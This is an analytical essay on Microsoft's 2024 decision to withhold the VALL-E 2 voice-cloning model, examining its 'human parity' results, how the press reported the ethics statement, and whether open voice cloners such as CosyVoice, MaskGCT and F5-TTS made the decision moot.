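# Microsoft's 2024 decision not to release the VALL-E 2 voice-cloning model

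## What VALL-E 2 does and what its "human parity" result shows

VALL-E 2 is a text-to-speech (TTS) system, software that turns written text into spoken audio, that Microsoft researchers presented in June 2024. Most earlier TTS systems learned one voice, or a fixed set of voices, from clean studio recordings. VALL-E 2 performs zero-shot voice cloning, which means it speaks new text in the voice of a person who isn't in its training data, working from a few seconds of that person's recorded speech (the voice prompt). The developers reported that the system had reached "human parity", and in the same paper they said they had no plans to put it in a product or open it to the public. How much that decision withheld from the public depends first on how good the model was, and the published results are more uneven than "human parity" suggests.

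### From VALL-E to VALL-E 2

The model builds on VALL-E. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presented VALL-E as a language model for sound. A language model for text predicts the next fragment of a word from the fragments before it. To do the same with speech, the developers first had to turn audio into a sequence of symbols. Raw audio is poorly suited to this because one second contains 24,000 numbers, each with 65,536 possible values. VALL-E therefore uses EnCodec, an existing neural network that compresses audio. EnCodec divides each second of sound into 75 steps and describes each step with eight codes, each from a table of 1,024. The first code gives the coarse outline of the sound, and each later code corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones. A decoder turns the codes back into audio.

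The model then clones a voice by continuing a recording of it. The user supplies the voice prompt, a transcript of it and the new text. One network takes the text and the prompt's codes and continues the sequence of first codes, step by step, as if the person in the recording had gone on talking. Another network fills in the remaining seven codes, one layer at a time, and the decoder produces the sound. A new speaker requires no retraining. The cloned voice depends mostly on the prompt. When Wang and colleagues withheld it from the first network, a software score for speaker similarity fell from 0.585 to 0.236. VALL-E also reproduced the speaker's emotion, such as anger, and the echo of the room where the prompt was recorded.

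VALL-E's weak point was the way it picked each code. The network assigns a probability to every code in the table, and VALL-E drew at random from the whole list. Occasionally it drew an unlikely code, and words came out unclear, repeated or missing. A safer method is nucleus sampling, which ranks the codes, keeps only the most probable ones up to a preset share of the total probability, and draws from those. But if the preset share is small, the model can get stuck repeating one code.

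In *VALL-E 2*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) combined the two methods in a rule they call repetition aware sampling. The system draws a code by nucleus sampling and counts how often it occurs among the last ten codes. If the code makes up more than a tenth of those, the system replaces it with a new draw from the full list.

In an invented example, the network gives code 417 a probability of 0.6 and spreads the other 0.4 over the remaining 1,023 codes. If nucleus sampling keeps the top half of the probability, it picks 417 every time, because that code alone covers the half. If 417 already fills three of the last ten places, its share is 0.3, which is over the limit, so the system redraws from the full list, where 417 has a 60 percent chance. If the probabilities stay the same, the chance that five redraws in a row all land on 417 is 0.6 to the fifth power, about 8 percent, so the loop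 usually breaks soon. A code that occurs only once in the last ten places has a share of exactly 0.1, which is not over the limit, so the first draw stands.

This small rule accounts for most of the improvement. For a fair comparison, Chen and colleagues retrained VALL-E on the new data. This baseline uses the same networks as the plain version of VALL-E 2, so only the sampling differs. On one test, the word error rate fell from 3.1 to 1.5 percent. Microsoft's demonstration page, *VALL-E Family*, includes sentences meant to cause errors in such a system, such as one with the word "mark" five times in a row.

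The other addition, grouped code modelling, mainly increases speed. The first network handles several consecutive steps as one unit and predicts their codes together. With groups of two, ten seconds of speech take 375 rounds of prediction instead of 750. Shorter sequences are also easier for the network to process, which helps with long prompts. Larger groups reduce accuracy, and with groups of eight the word error rate rose to 4.2 percent. The version that produced the headline result uses no grouping. Raters scored speech generated with groups of two 0.167 points below real recordings for naturalness.

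### What "human parity" means in the paper

Chen and colleagues define human parity as having a lower word error rate than real recordings and higher scores for naturalness and speaker similarity. The word error rate is the percentage of words that speech recognition software gets wrong when it transcribes the audio. Human listeners supply the other two scores. A lead of any size is enough. An earlier system for a single voice, *NaturalSpeech* (2022), had to meet a stricter standard. Its developers collected 20 judgements on each of 50 sentences, tested whether the difference from real recordings was statistically significant, and found that it was not (-0.01 points, p = 0.69).

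The main test used LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. The researchers took one sentence from each of 40 speakers and gave the model another recording of the same speaker as the voice prompt. Twenty native speakers of American English compared the naturalness of each clone with that of the real recording on a scale from -3 to 3, and the clones came out ahead by 0.033. They also rated each clip's similarity to the prompt from 1 to 5. The clones averaged 4.61, and the speakers' own recordings averaged 4.13. On a larger set of LibriSpeech sentences, the word error rate was 1.5 percent for the clones and 1.6 percent for the real recordings.

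So VALL-E 2 met the definition on LibriSpeech, but two of the three margins are tiny. If all 20 raters judged all 40 pairs, they made 800 judgements, and an average of 0.033 is a net surplus of about 26 points. Chen and colleagues print no margin of error for that average. The word error rate measures clarity more than humanness, and researchers have found voice clones more intelligible than human speech in noisy surroundings, according to the Acoustical Society of America's *AI voices are easier to understand than human voices* (2026).

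*Autoregressive Speech Synthesis without Vector Quantization* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) followed within weeks and introduced a successor called MELLE. Seven of the VALL-E 2 paper's nine authors also signed this one. The paper reports a new listening test on 40 LibriSpeech samples, in which VALL-E 2 fell slightly short of real speech, scoring 0.085 points lower on naturalness and 3.88 against 3.94 on similarity. A different speech recogniser also made more errors on the clones (2.44 percent) than on the real recordings (2.15 percent), so VALL-E 2 fell short on all three measures.

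One known difference between the two listening tests is that Meng and colleagues used the original files of the real recordings, whereas the earlier test used versions converted to a higher sampling rate. Nobody seems to have checked whether this or a different panel of listeners explains the change. The gaps are small in both directions, which suggests that VALL-E 2 was about level with real speech in naturalness on audiobook sentences, and that which comes out ahead depends on the details of the test.

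### The second dataset

The researchers also claim parity on VCTK, a set of sentences read by speakers with a wide range of accents. They tested VALL-E 2 with 60 speakers and prompts of three lengths. It scored higher than the real recordings on naturalness in every version listed, by 0.079 to 0.217 points. This is less impressive than it looks, because the original VALL-E had already scored 0.04 above real speech on VCTK in 2023. Wang and colleagues attributed that earlier result mainly to the short sentences and to background noise in some of the real recordings.

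On similarity the result goes the other way.

| Length of voice prompt | Real recordings | VALL-E 2, no grouping | VALL-E 2, groups of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 4.47 | 4.42 | 4.47 |
| 5 seconds | 4.53 | 4.28 | 4.14 |
| 10 seconds | 4.74 | 3.95 | 4.26 |

The best result, with 3-second prompts and groups of two, is a tie with the real recordings, and the definition requires more than a tie. Chen and colleagues describe the 3-second results as the same as or better than real speech, which is fair for the two listener scores taken together. With 10-second prompts, the clones score at least half a point lower than the real recordings, perhaps because a longer sample gives raters more to compare the clone with.

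The word error rate on VCTK also falls short of human parity, at least on a first attempt. Real recordings scored 0.3 percent, while VALL-E 2 with 3-second prompts scored 0.9 percent without grouping and 1.5 percent with groups of two. The ungrouped version reached 0.0 only when the researchers generated five takes of each sentence and kept the best, which they chose largely by word error rate, the same measure they were reporting. A real user could also generate five takes, and someone preparing a fake recording probably would, but the result doesn't show parity on a single take.

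### How a clone can outscore the speaker

On LibriSpeech, VALL-E 2's cloned speech scored 4.61 for similarity to the original speaker, while real recordings of the same speakers scored 4.13. Taken literally, this strange result means that the clones sounded more like the speakers than the speakers' own recordings did.

The raters, however, were comparing a voice prompt with a second recording, and nobody sounds quite the same in two recordings. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, pointed out that an audiobook reader's tone and style can differ a good deal from one LibriSpeech sentence to another. When they asked raters to compare two real recordings of the same person, the average score was 4.33 on LibriSpeech and 4.67 on the cleaner VCTK. Hsu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Generative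 Modeling for Controllable Speech Synthesis*, observed that background noise also varies in LibriSpeech. A clone largely avoids this loss of similarity because the model continues the prompt and tends to reproduce its mood and room sound along with the voice.

Listeners who don't know a voice are especially likely to mistake such variation for a change of speaker. *Flexible voices*, a review of research on voice recognition by Lavan, Burton and colleagues (2018), describes an experiment in which listeners sorted 30 short clips from a television show by speaker. The clips came from two people, but listeners who had never seen the show thought they heard between four and nine.

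Weaker systems also outscore real speakers on similarity, as they should if this explanation is right. In the same LibriSpeech test, the retrained VALL-E scored 4.45 on similarity, above the real recordings, although raters found it clearly less natural than real speech (-0.268). *NaturalSpeech 3* (2024), a system from three months before VALL-E 2, had beaten real recordings on similarity by 0.16 points. A similarity score above that of real speech is therefore weak evidence of a perfect imitation.

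Much also depends on what raters take "similar" to mean, and research groups instruct them differently. Jia and colleagues told raters to ignore audio quality, and *VoiceStar* (2025) told them not to penalise natural variation in a voice. But *VoiceCraft* (2024) told raters to consider acoustic conditions and background noise, and *MELD* (2026) told them to consider emotion and audio quality. Under instructions like these, a clone scores higher if it reproduces the recording conditions as well as the voice. Chen and colleagues describe their score only as the speaker similarity between the speech and the original prompt, so it is unclear what their raters were told to count as similar.

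In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) played pairs of clips to 304 people and asked whether both came from the same person. The median listener said yes every time when both clips were real recordings of one speaker, and 83.3 percent of the time when one was a clone. Listeners therefore accepted clones less often than real recordings, though still often enough to worry about. The clones came from the company ElevenLabs, not from VALL-E 2.

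### What the tests leave open

High ratings in side-by-side comparisons do not establish that listeners would take a voice for human. Such ratings were common around the time of VALL-E 2. Of the 13 systems with research papers surveyed in *TTSDS2* (2025), seven had reported scores close to or above those of real speech. *The State Of TTS* (Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether voices passed for human, by having listeners hear one clip at a time and label it human or machine. On LibriSpeech, listeners labelled real recordings human 71 percent of the time and clips from the best of five open systems 47 percent of the time, even though that system's developers had reported naturalness above real speech on another dataset. Two commercial systems matched real speech on a set of conversational recordings. The test did not include VALL-E 2, so we don't know whether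 that model would have matched real speech or fallen short.

VALL-E 2 did less well on speaker verification software, which checks whether two recordings come from the same person, than it did with the raters. On LibriSpeech, Chen and colleagues report an average score of 0.643 for clones and 0.779 for real recordings, on a scale from -1 to 1. Real recordings that had been encoded and decoded by the codec scored 0.715, so nearly half of the gap may come from compression. Other systems have since closed the gap on a different English test, for which *CosyVoice 3* (2025) lists 0.734 for real recordings and 0.762 for a system called Seed-TTS, and *PilotTTS* (2026) reports 0.815.

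These averages don't show whether a clone would pass a voice log-in. A log-in accepts any recording that scores above its threshold, so a score of 0.643 could pass at one company and fail at another. Chen and colleagues name spoofing voice identification as a risk, but they don't report trying to fool such a system.

They also don't report a test with listeners who know the speaker, as a parent or colleague answering the phone would. Familiarity seems to matter. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, people rated how trustworthy, attractive and competent a friend's voice sounded in real recordings and in clones. They rated the clones lower than the recordings or about the same, while strangers tended to rate the clones higher. These ratings are only indirect evidence of how easily a clone could fool a friend.

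Chen and colleagues say their conclusion is based only on the LibriSpeech and VCTK datasets. Both consist of people reading aloud, which sounds different from someone pleading for money over the phone.

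## What Microsoft said and three ways of reading it

Most of what the public knows about Microsoft's decision comes from a short ethics statement on VALL-E 2's demonstration page. News sites described the model as "too dangerous to release", but the researchers didn't write that. Their statement is consistent with at least three explanations of why Microsoft kept the model private.

### The statement, clause by clause

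Microsoft begins by calling VALL-E 2 "purely a research project" and adds that it "currently" has "no plans" to build the model into a product or "expand access to the public". This describes the team's intentions at the time but doesn't promise to keep the model private. Microsoft gives no date or event that would lead it to reconsider.

The researchers then list possible uses, including education, entertainment, journalism, accessibility, translation and chatbots. In the paper's abstract, they also mention generating speech for people with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke, or with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that weakens the muscles used for speaking. After the list, they caution that how closely a clone resembles the speaker and how natural it sounds depend on the length and quality of the voice prompt and on background noise.

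They turn to misuse only after this, writing that the model "may carry potential risks" and giving two examples, "spoofing voice identification" and impersonating a particular person. They don't estimate how likely either one is or how much harm it could do.

The sentence on consent is strange. The researchers write that they ran their experiments "under the assumption that the user agrees to be the target speaker". That fits a person cloning their own voice, but the voices in the published tests came from the LibriSpeech and VCTK datasets, whose speakers weren't users of the system. VCTK's creators recorded it for a voice-cloning toolkit, so its speakers probably expected someone to synthesise their voices. The volunteers who read LibriSpeech's audiobooks had less reason to expect it.

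The researchers said that a system for real-world use with new speakers should include a protocol to ensure that speakers approve the use of their voice, and a model that detects synthetic speech. The consent protocol depends on the developer controlling access, because anyone running a downloaded copy could remove it. A detector can be useful without that control, since a bank could run it on any incoming call. The researchers don't report building either safeguard. In their paper, they say only that a detector is possible, as Wang and colleagues had already said about the first VALL-E in 2023.

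On the page, Microsoft also invites people to report suspected abusive or illegal use of VALL-E 2 through a company web portal, which is odd because the public couldn't use the model.

The researchers never call the model too dangerous, and they never give the risks as their reason for having no plans to release it. On the demonstration page, sentences on uses and sound quality separate the statement about plans from the discussion of risks. The paper's closing paragraph on broader impacts covers the risks, consent and safeguards but doesn't mention plans. It is reasonable to suspect a connection, but that is an inference.

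### Wording that Microsoft used elsewhere

Much of the text dates from January 2023, when Wang and colleagues named the same two risks in nearly the same words, though they wrote nothing about consent, speaker approval or plans for release. Two other VALL-E family papers came out in summer 2024: *VALL-E R* (2024), on a variant designed to skip and repeat fewer words, and the MELLE paper by Meng and colleagues. The table compares their ethics texts with the one on VALL-E 2's page.

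| Text | "Purely a research project" | "No plans" | Misuse risks | Assumed consent | Safeguards for real-world use | Abuse reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues on VALL-E, January 2023 | No | No | Yes | No | Detector only | No |
| *VALL-E R*, June 2024 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Speaker approval and detector | No |
| Microsoft on VALL-E 2, demonstration page, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Speaker approval and detector | Yes |
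| Meng and colleagues on MELLE, first version, July 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Speaker approval and detector | Yes |
| Meng and colleagues on MELLE, later version | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Speaker approval and detector | No |

The first MELLE text is almost a copy of the VALL-E 2 statement with the name changed. In the later version, Meng and colleagues dropped the sentence about plans and the abuse portal without explaining why, and kept nearly everything else. Microsoft's overview page for the VALL-E family has the same statement without its first two sentences. The company updated that page after VALL-E 2 came out, so it can't show the 2023 wording.

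*E2 TTS* (2024), another voice-cloning paper from Microsoft that June, ends without a paragraph on ethics, although its system was about as good as VALL-E 2. Raters scored the best version of E2 TTS 0.05 points below real recordings for naturalness. They preferred the clone in a third of the samples and the real recording in another third, and rated the rest as equal.

### From "no plans" to "too dangerous"

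The earliest coverage was technical. Synced's *Microsoft's VALL-E 2*, from 11 June 2024, explains the new sampling rule and reports the parity result but doesn't mention misuse or release. Synced wrote that samples "will be posted" on the demonstration page, which wasn't ready yet.

By July, Live Science had turned Microsoft's lack of current plans into a refusal and given the refusal a cause. Its headline, *AI speech generator 'reaches human parity'*, continued with "but it's too dangerous to release, scientists say", and the article said Microsoft "will not release" the model "due to potential misuse risks". Live Science also quoted the sentences about plans and risks back to back, leaving out the text between them, and moved the list of uses further down. Someone who read only the article would naturally take the risks as the reason Microsoft wasn't releasing the model.

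Tom's Guide credited its sister site, Live Science, but went further in *Microsoft just made an AI voice generator so convincing it's too dangerous to release*, saying that the researchers themselves considered release "irresponsible and dangerous". Neither word appears in the statement. Later in the article, Tom's Guide was more careful and gave misuse as only part of the reason for not releasing the model.

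The Decoder, a news site about AI, said in its headline that Microsoft's team was "afraid to release" the model, and its article linked the risks to the lack of release plans with a "therefore". It also replaced the detector with a method for digitally marking synthetic speech, which is a different safeguard because a developer has to add a mark when the system generates the audio, while a detector can look for traces of synthesis in unmarked recordings. TechSpot's milder account described the model as "apparently so lifelike" that Microsoft had no plans to open it up. That makes quality the reason instead of danger, but Microsoft didn't give that reason either.

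None of these four articles quotes a researcher outside Microsoft, or anything from the developers beyond their published text. Named experts who praised or criticised the decision at the time are hard to find. The press took the view that Microsoft was being careful. The other two explanations below are possible arguments, but no prominent critic seems to have made them about VALL-E 2.

Smith's *Microsoft Open-Sources VALL-E 2*, an AI-generated article from April 2026, makes the opposite error. It reports that Microsoft has published the model's code and weights, but no official release is known. It also misstates the amount of training data.

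### Prudent restraint

If Microsoft did hold VALL-E 2 back because of the risks, it had a good argument. A company that publishes a model's weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run it, can't take them back if the harm turns out worse than expected. Keeping them private leaves the company free to publish later, which matters when nobody knows how much damage a voice cloner will do. The people most at risk, those whose voices are copied and those who get the fake calls, also have no say in the release. And the researchers hadn't reported building the safeguards that they themselves thought real-world use required.

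Other developers made this argument openly. OpenAI previewed its Voice Engine with a small group of partners in March 2024 and cited the potential for misuse as its reason for not releasing it more widely. Meta had given the same reason in June 2023 for keeping Voicebox's model and code private. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, cited AI safety when it withheld the code and weights of Seed-TTS in June 2024, although it offered speech generation in its own products. Microsoft's statement doesn't make this caution explicit, but the other companies' statements show that the concern was common in the industry, which makes it more likely that Microsoft's researchers shared it.

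There is some later evidence that they did. Shujie Liu and Jinyu Li, who co-wrote the VALL-E 2 paper, also co-wrote *Position* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which discusses how researchers should evaluate TTS systems. *Position* lists voice impersonation among the most immediate risks to society from modern TTS. It calls traceability, the ability to detect synthetic speech and find out where it came from, a "key requirement" for secure deployment, and recommends watermarks that listeners can't hear. But it came out more than a year after VALL-E 2, and it argues for better testing without defending the withholding of models or discussing the 2024 decision.

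The irreversibility argument also addresses only half of what Microsoft said. It is a strong case against publishing the weights, but Microsoft also had no plans for a product, which it could have withdrawn. It could have offered VALL-E 2 through gated access, running the model on its own service for approved customers under conditions it could enforce. That would have let it check consent and shut the service down if problems arose. Fear of misuse could still explain why Microsoft didn't do this, for instance if the consent check wasn't ready, but irreversibility can't.

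Withholding VALL-E 2 also has drawbacks. People who are losing their speech can't use it. Outside researchers can't generate large amounts of its speech to train a detector on, which makes that safeguard, one of the two, harder for anyone but Microsoft to build.

### A gesture without effect

A sceptic could accept that the researchers were sincere and still think the decision achieved nothing. Withholding a model prevents only the marginal risk, the harm that a release would add to what people can already do with existing tools. Companies already sold voice cloning in 2024. The Decoder mentioned one of them, ElevenLabs, though it wrote that ElevenLabs needed longer recordings than VALL-E 2. Yang and colleagues write that the growing number of open models and paid services makes misuse easier, including phone fraud and disinformation.

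Microsoft also published much of the information needed to rebuild the model. The paper gives the new sampling rule and its settings, and the training data come from public audiobook recordings. On LibriSpeech, a version trained on 10,000 hours of speech did about as well as the full one trained on 50,000, so someone could rebuild the model with a fifth of the data. Microsoft's own researchers had shown that this kind of rebuilding works. *E2 TTS* trained its own version of Voicebox, which Meta had withheld, as a comparison for its system. The rebuilt Voicebox had a word error rate of 2.1 or 2.2 percent on LibriSpeech sentences, depending on the training data, close to the 2.0 percent for real recordings.

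That example is weaker evidence than it seems, because Microsoft's speech researchers have skills and computing power that most fraudsters lack. A scammer wants a tool to download and run. If the free tools of 2024 were clearly worse than VALL-E 2, or much harder to use, keeping the model private may have made some difference.

The sceptic also argues that the warning worked as advertising. Danger does serve as a sign of quality in the July headlines, which describe a model "so convincing" that nobody may have it, and they probably reached many people who would never have read about a sampling rule. But journalists added that drama, and a benefit to Microsoft isn't evidence of a motive. The ethics statement is hedged, comes after the audio samples, and warns that the quality of a clone varies. A marketing department would be unlikely to write it that way.

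### Ordinary research practice

It is also possible that nobody at Microsoft made much of a decision, and that "no plans" was meant literally. Researchers often build a model, publish a paper and some samples, and move on. Turning the model into a product or a public download takes work, such as legal review, documentation and support, and someone has to want to do it.

The wording fits this explanation well. The risk sentence dates from 2023, and Meng and colleagues reused the whole statement for MELLE within weeks. The abuse portal makes little sense for a private model but would make sense in standard text that people paste in without much thought. E2 TTS also casts doubt on the headlines, because it has no warning at the end, as one would expect if Microsoft had concluded that voice cloning of this quality was too dangerous for the public.

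Still, the text changed between January 2023 and the summer of 2024. Somebody added the passages on consent and speaker approval, so the researchers or their reviewers were giving the risks more thought. The sentence about plans accompanies VALL-E 2 and MELLE, whose developers reported speech about as natural as a human's, but it is missing from *VALL-E R*, which raters scored 0.26 points below real speech on a scale from -1 to 1. The team may have saved the sentence for its best models, or the difference may only reflect who edited which text, since the sentence is also missing from the broader-impacts paragraph of VALL-E 2's own paper.

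Routine practice best explains the wording, but the wording doesn't establish why Microsoft kept the model private. Microsoft could have used a standard statement even if it made a deliberate decision about VALL-E 2, and it hasn't said whether anyone proposed releasing the model and was overruled. The sceptic's main point is that keeping the model private may have had little effect, whether Microsoft did it out of caution or habit.

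## Whether open voice-cloning tools made the decision moot

In June 2024, free tools could clone a voice, but noticeably worse than VALL-E 2 could. A comparable tool became free to download about four months later. The sceptic's argument that keeping VALL-E 2 private prevented very little harm depends on two conditions, that such a tool was already available in June and that people who wanted to misuse a cloned voice would have used it anyway. The second condition fits the best-documented case, but there is little evidence on which tools most scammers use.

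### Measuring marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, judge the marginal risk of open weights against older technology, closed models or another reference point. Their assessment has six steps. An analyst first describes the threat and who would carry it out, the harm that already occurs without the model, and the existing defences. The analyst then presents evidence that the model adds to the harm, judges how easily new defences could counter the added harm, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

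When Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven studies of misuse, they found the analysis incomplete in six. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019), their example for voice-cloning scams, describes the threat clearly but hardly compares open voice cloners with closed ones or with other technology. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't measure open models systematically against existing tools. Nobody seems to have published a marginal-risk analysis of VALL-E 2 either.

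Releasing VALL-E 2 could have increased harm even if every scammer already had a free voice-cloning tool. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scammers make 1,000 calls with a free tool and deceive 20 people, and that a better clone would deceive 25. The better clone would then add five victims. So anyone who argues that free tools made the decision moot has to show either that those tools were about as good as VALL-E 2 or that better quality wouldn't have produced more victims.

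### What people could download in June 2024

At least five free voice cloners were available when Microsoft decided not to release VALL-E 2. The company Coqui released XTTS-v2 in November 2023, and researchers at Columbia University published the weights of StyleTTS 2 the same month. OpenVoice and GPT-SoVITS followed around the start of 2024, and VoiceCraft in March. All five could imitate a voice from a short recording, so people could still clone voices without VALL-E 2.

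The quality of these open tools is harder to compare with VALL-E 2's because no published test seems to have used the same sentences for both, and outsiders can't run one without the model. *F5-TTS* (2024) warns that developers tested earlier English systems on different parts of LibriSpeech, with unpublished lists of voice prompts. The fairest substitute is to compare each system with the real recordings in its own test.

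The table does this for LibriSpeech. The scores for XTTS-v2, VoiceCraft and MaskGCT come from *MaskGCT* (2024). Those for GPT-SoVITS, OpenVoice and the two versions of CosyVoice come from *CosyVoice 2* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024), and those for VALL-E 2 and F5-TTS from their own papers. Du and colleagues measured similarity with different software from the other papers, and the speech recognisers also vary between papers, so only the two numbers within a cell are comparable with each other.

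| System | Weights public | Word error rate, clone / real (%) | Software similarity, clone / real | Naturalness against real speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VALL-E 2 | Never | 1.5 / 1.6 | 0.643 / 0.779 | +0.03 |
| XTTS-v2 | November 2023 | 4.2 / 1.9 | 0.51 / 0.68 | -0.98 |
| GPT-SoVITS | January 2024 | 5.1 / 2.7 | 0.405 / 0.697 | No rating |
| OpenVoice | Early 2024 | 3.5 / 2.7 | 0.299 / 0.697 | No rating |
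| VoiceCraft | March 2024 | 4.7 / 1.9 | 0.45 / 0.68 | -0.33 |
| CosyVoice | July 2024 | 2.9 / 2.7 | 0.743 / 0.697 | No rating |
| MaskGCT | October 2024 | 2.6 / 1.9 | 0.687 / 0.68 | +0.10 |
| F5-TTS | October 2024 | 2.4 / 2.2 | 0.66 / 0.69 | No rating |
| CosyVoice 2 | December 2024 | 2.5 / 2.7 | 0.745 / 0.697 | No rating |

The tools from before June 2024 all made clearly more word errors than real recordings, while VALL-E 2 made about as many. When software measured similarity to the speaker, XTTS-v2 came fairly close to VALL-E 2, falling 0.17 short of real recordings against VALL-E 2's 0.14. But listeners rated XTTS-v2 almost a full point below real speech for naturalness. For similarity to the speaker, they gave it 3.02 out of 5 and VoiceCraft 3.52, compared with 4.05 for real recordings. Those similarity scores are poor, since even the retrained first VALL-E had beaten real recordings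 on that measure.

The gap may be smaller in practice than in these tests. The developers of a newer system ran each test and had little reason to get the best results from an older tool. The tests also cover only cloning from a short voice prompt, whereas GPT-SoVITS can be adapted to one voice with about a minute of audio, and a politician or podcaster has hours of it online. The table is a better guide to the gap when a scammer has only a short clip of a private person's voice.

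### How quickly open models caught up

Alibaba's CosyVoice, a possible match for VALL-E 2, was public within weeks, by July 2024. In a test by Du and colleagues, its word error rate was close to that of real recordings, and it scored higher than they did on speaker similarity. Other teams got mixed results. The F5-TTS paper reported a word error rate of 3.6 percent for CosyVoice and 2.2 percent for real speech. Raters in that study found CosyVoice about as natural as real recordings on another English test set, but raters in the MaskGCT study scored it 0.41 points below real speech on a version of the same set.

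The evidence is firmer for October 2024, when the weights of MaskGCT and F5-TTS came out. MaskGCT's raters put it 0.10 points above real speech, with a margin of error of 0.16, so it was about level, as VALL-E 2 had been. F5-TTS had nearly the same word error rate as real recordings, and its raters preferred it to real speech by 0.31 points on the other English set. Its developers trained it in just over a week on eight Nvidia A100 chips. In December, CosyVoice 2 did better than real recordings on all three automatic measures its developers used. These results put the best open models level with VALL-E 2 about four months after Microsoft's paper. Newer open models have followed, including CosyVoice 3, whose weights came out in December 2025 according to Hugging Face's *Fun CosyVoice3 0.5B 2512*.

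Clean audiobook sentences are an easy test, however. *RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open voice cloners under rougher conditions, including XTTS-v2, OpenVoice, StyleTTS 2, F5-TTS, MaskGCT, CosyVoice 2 and Microsoft's own VibeVoice. Its 14,370 test items were adapted from eight public speech collections and cover 204 speakers. The researchers varied the texts and voice prompts, added noise to the prompts and compressed the finished audio.

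Every model made more word errors on long texts. Other people talking in the background of the voice prompt made all the clones worse, although ordinary background noise barely changed the word error rate of about half the models. Simulated phone lines distorted the clones noticeably. When the models read scripts from real robocalls, word errors generally rose a little, and an AI judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, rated the voices as matching the emotion of the text less well than they did for ordinary sentences. A clone of a relative's voice is presumably less convincing if it pleads for money in a flat tone, so open tools still have weaknesses that matter for fraud.

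Jin and colleagues also measured how well nine detectors could tell the clones from real speech. They report the equal error rate, which is a detector's error rate at the setting where it misses clones as often as it flags real recordings; 50 percent is no better than guessing. The median across the detectors was 3 percent for OpenVoice and 5 percent for XTTS-v2, but 34 percent for CosyVoice 2 and 41 percent for Qwen3-TTS, an Alibaba model from 2026. Age doesn't fully explain these differences, because two models from 2025, OZSpeech and PlayDiffusion, were the easiest to detect.

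This matters for the sceptic's argument because a model whose output evades detection adds a danger that XTTS-v2 and OpenVoice mostly didn't pose. The test didn't include VALL-E 2, so we don't know whether its speech would have been hard to detect.

### What Microsoft gave away in the paper

Even without the weights, other developers could learn much from what Microsoft published. Chen and colleagues describe the sampling rule, the source of the audiobooks, the networks and the training procedure, which requires only recordings and their transcripts. EnCodec and Vocos, the decoder that turns EnCodec's codes back into sound, are free to download. The training ran on 16 Nvidia V100 chips, a 2017 model that many university groups could access.

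The recipe has some gaps. For example, it omits the peak learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. The finding that 10,000 hours of speech do nearly as well as 50,000 holds only for audiobooks. On VCTK, similarity kept improving as the researchers added data.

Other people had already rebuilt the first VALL-E. *Amphion* (2023), which presents a free audio toolkit, reports a version that matched Microsoft's original on voice similarity as measured by software (0.51) and had a slightly lower word error rate (3.4 against 3.8 percent), though it was tested on longer clips. Most earlier open versions had used only a few hundred hours of speech. *Metis* (2025) used an Amphion version trained on 45,000 hours as a baseline, and *Pseudo-Autoregressive Neural Codec Language Models for Efficient Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2025) trained its own VALL-E with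 open code. Rebuilt versions don't always perform well. One in MaskGCT's test had a word error rate of 5.9 percent, and listeners rated it 0.52 points below real speech.

The plain version of VALL-E 2 differs from VALL-E mainly in its new sampling rule, which takes a few lines of code. Microsoft's paper introduced the rule as "Repetition Aware Sampling" in June 2024, and the CosyVoice roadmap on Hugging Face lists a method with the same name under August. So the most important improvement in VALL-E 2 reached an open voice cloner within about two months. No public copy of VALL-E 2 with matching scores seems to exist, but by October developers had little reason to make one.

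Ovadya and Whittlestone distinguish software that almost anyone can use for harm from detailed information that helps only people with some technical skill. Microsoft withheld the software and published the information. That is reasonable if the main worry is ordinary fraudsters, but it does little to stop a skilled team from building similar software and publishing it for fraudsters to download.

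### Which tools misusers choose

The best-documented misuse from the period involved a paid service. In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received robocalls in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in it. Paul Carpenter, a magician, told NBC News that a political consultant had paid him to make the recording. He said he used ElevenLabs and that the job took less than 20 minutes and cost a dollar. ElevenLabs suspended the account used, and the Federal Communications Commission later fined the consultant, Steve Kramer, $6 million.

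Voice-cloning services often did little to check consent. Consumer Reports assessed six of them in 2025, and its researchers could easily clone a voice from public recordings with four (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo). These four companies relied mainly on users to confirm that they had the right to clone the voice.

Cloned voices could also be hard to recognise. In the study by Barrington, Cooper and Farid, listeners correctly identified ElevenLabs clones as AI-generated only about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing between two answers.

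All this supports the sceptic. Someone who wanted a convincing fake in 2024 could buy one cheaply from a website without knowing how to install a research model. But one robocall doesn't show what fraudsters generally use, and reports of voice-clone scams seldom name the software. The known cases may also overrepresent commercial services, because companies keep customer records that help investigators identify the tool, while someone who runs a downloaded model leaves much less evidence.

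With open weights, there is also no provider that can suspend a user, as ElevenLabs did after the robocall. In June 2024, people who wanted to misuse voice cloning probably couldn't find an open tool that matched the quality of a commercial service. Releasing VALL-E 2's weights would have given them one several months before MaskGCT and F5-TTS did, which is the strongest argument that withholding the weights made a difference.

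### What the delay could have been worth

A delay of a few months can matter if defenders use the time. Ovadya and Whittlestone argue that slowing the spread of a technology may give society time to strengthen its defences, but they don't measure this effect. In 2019, OpenAI deliberately delayed the full release of GPT-2, a text generator, by releasing larger versions in stages between February and November. Kapoor and colleagues note that the company found no evidence of misuse in that time. This could mean that the delay worked or that it was unnecessary.

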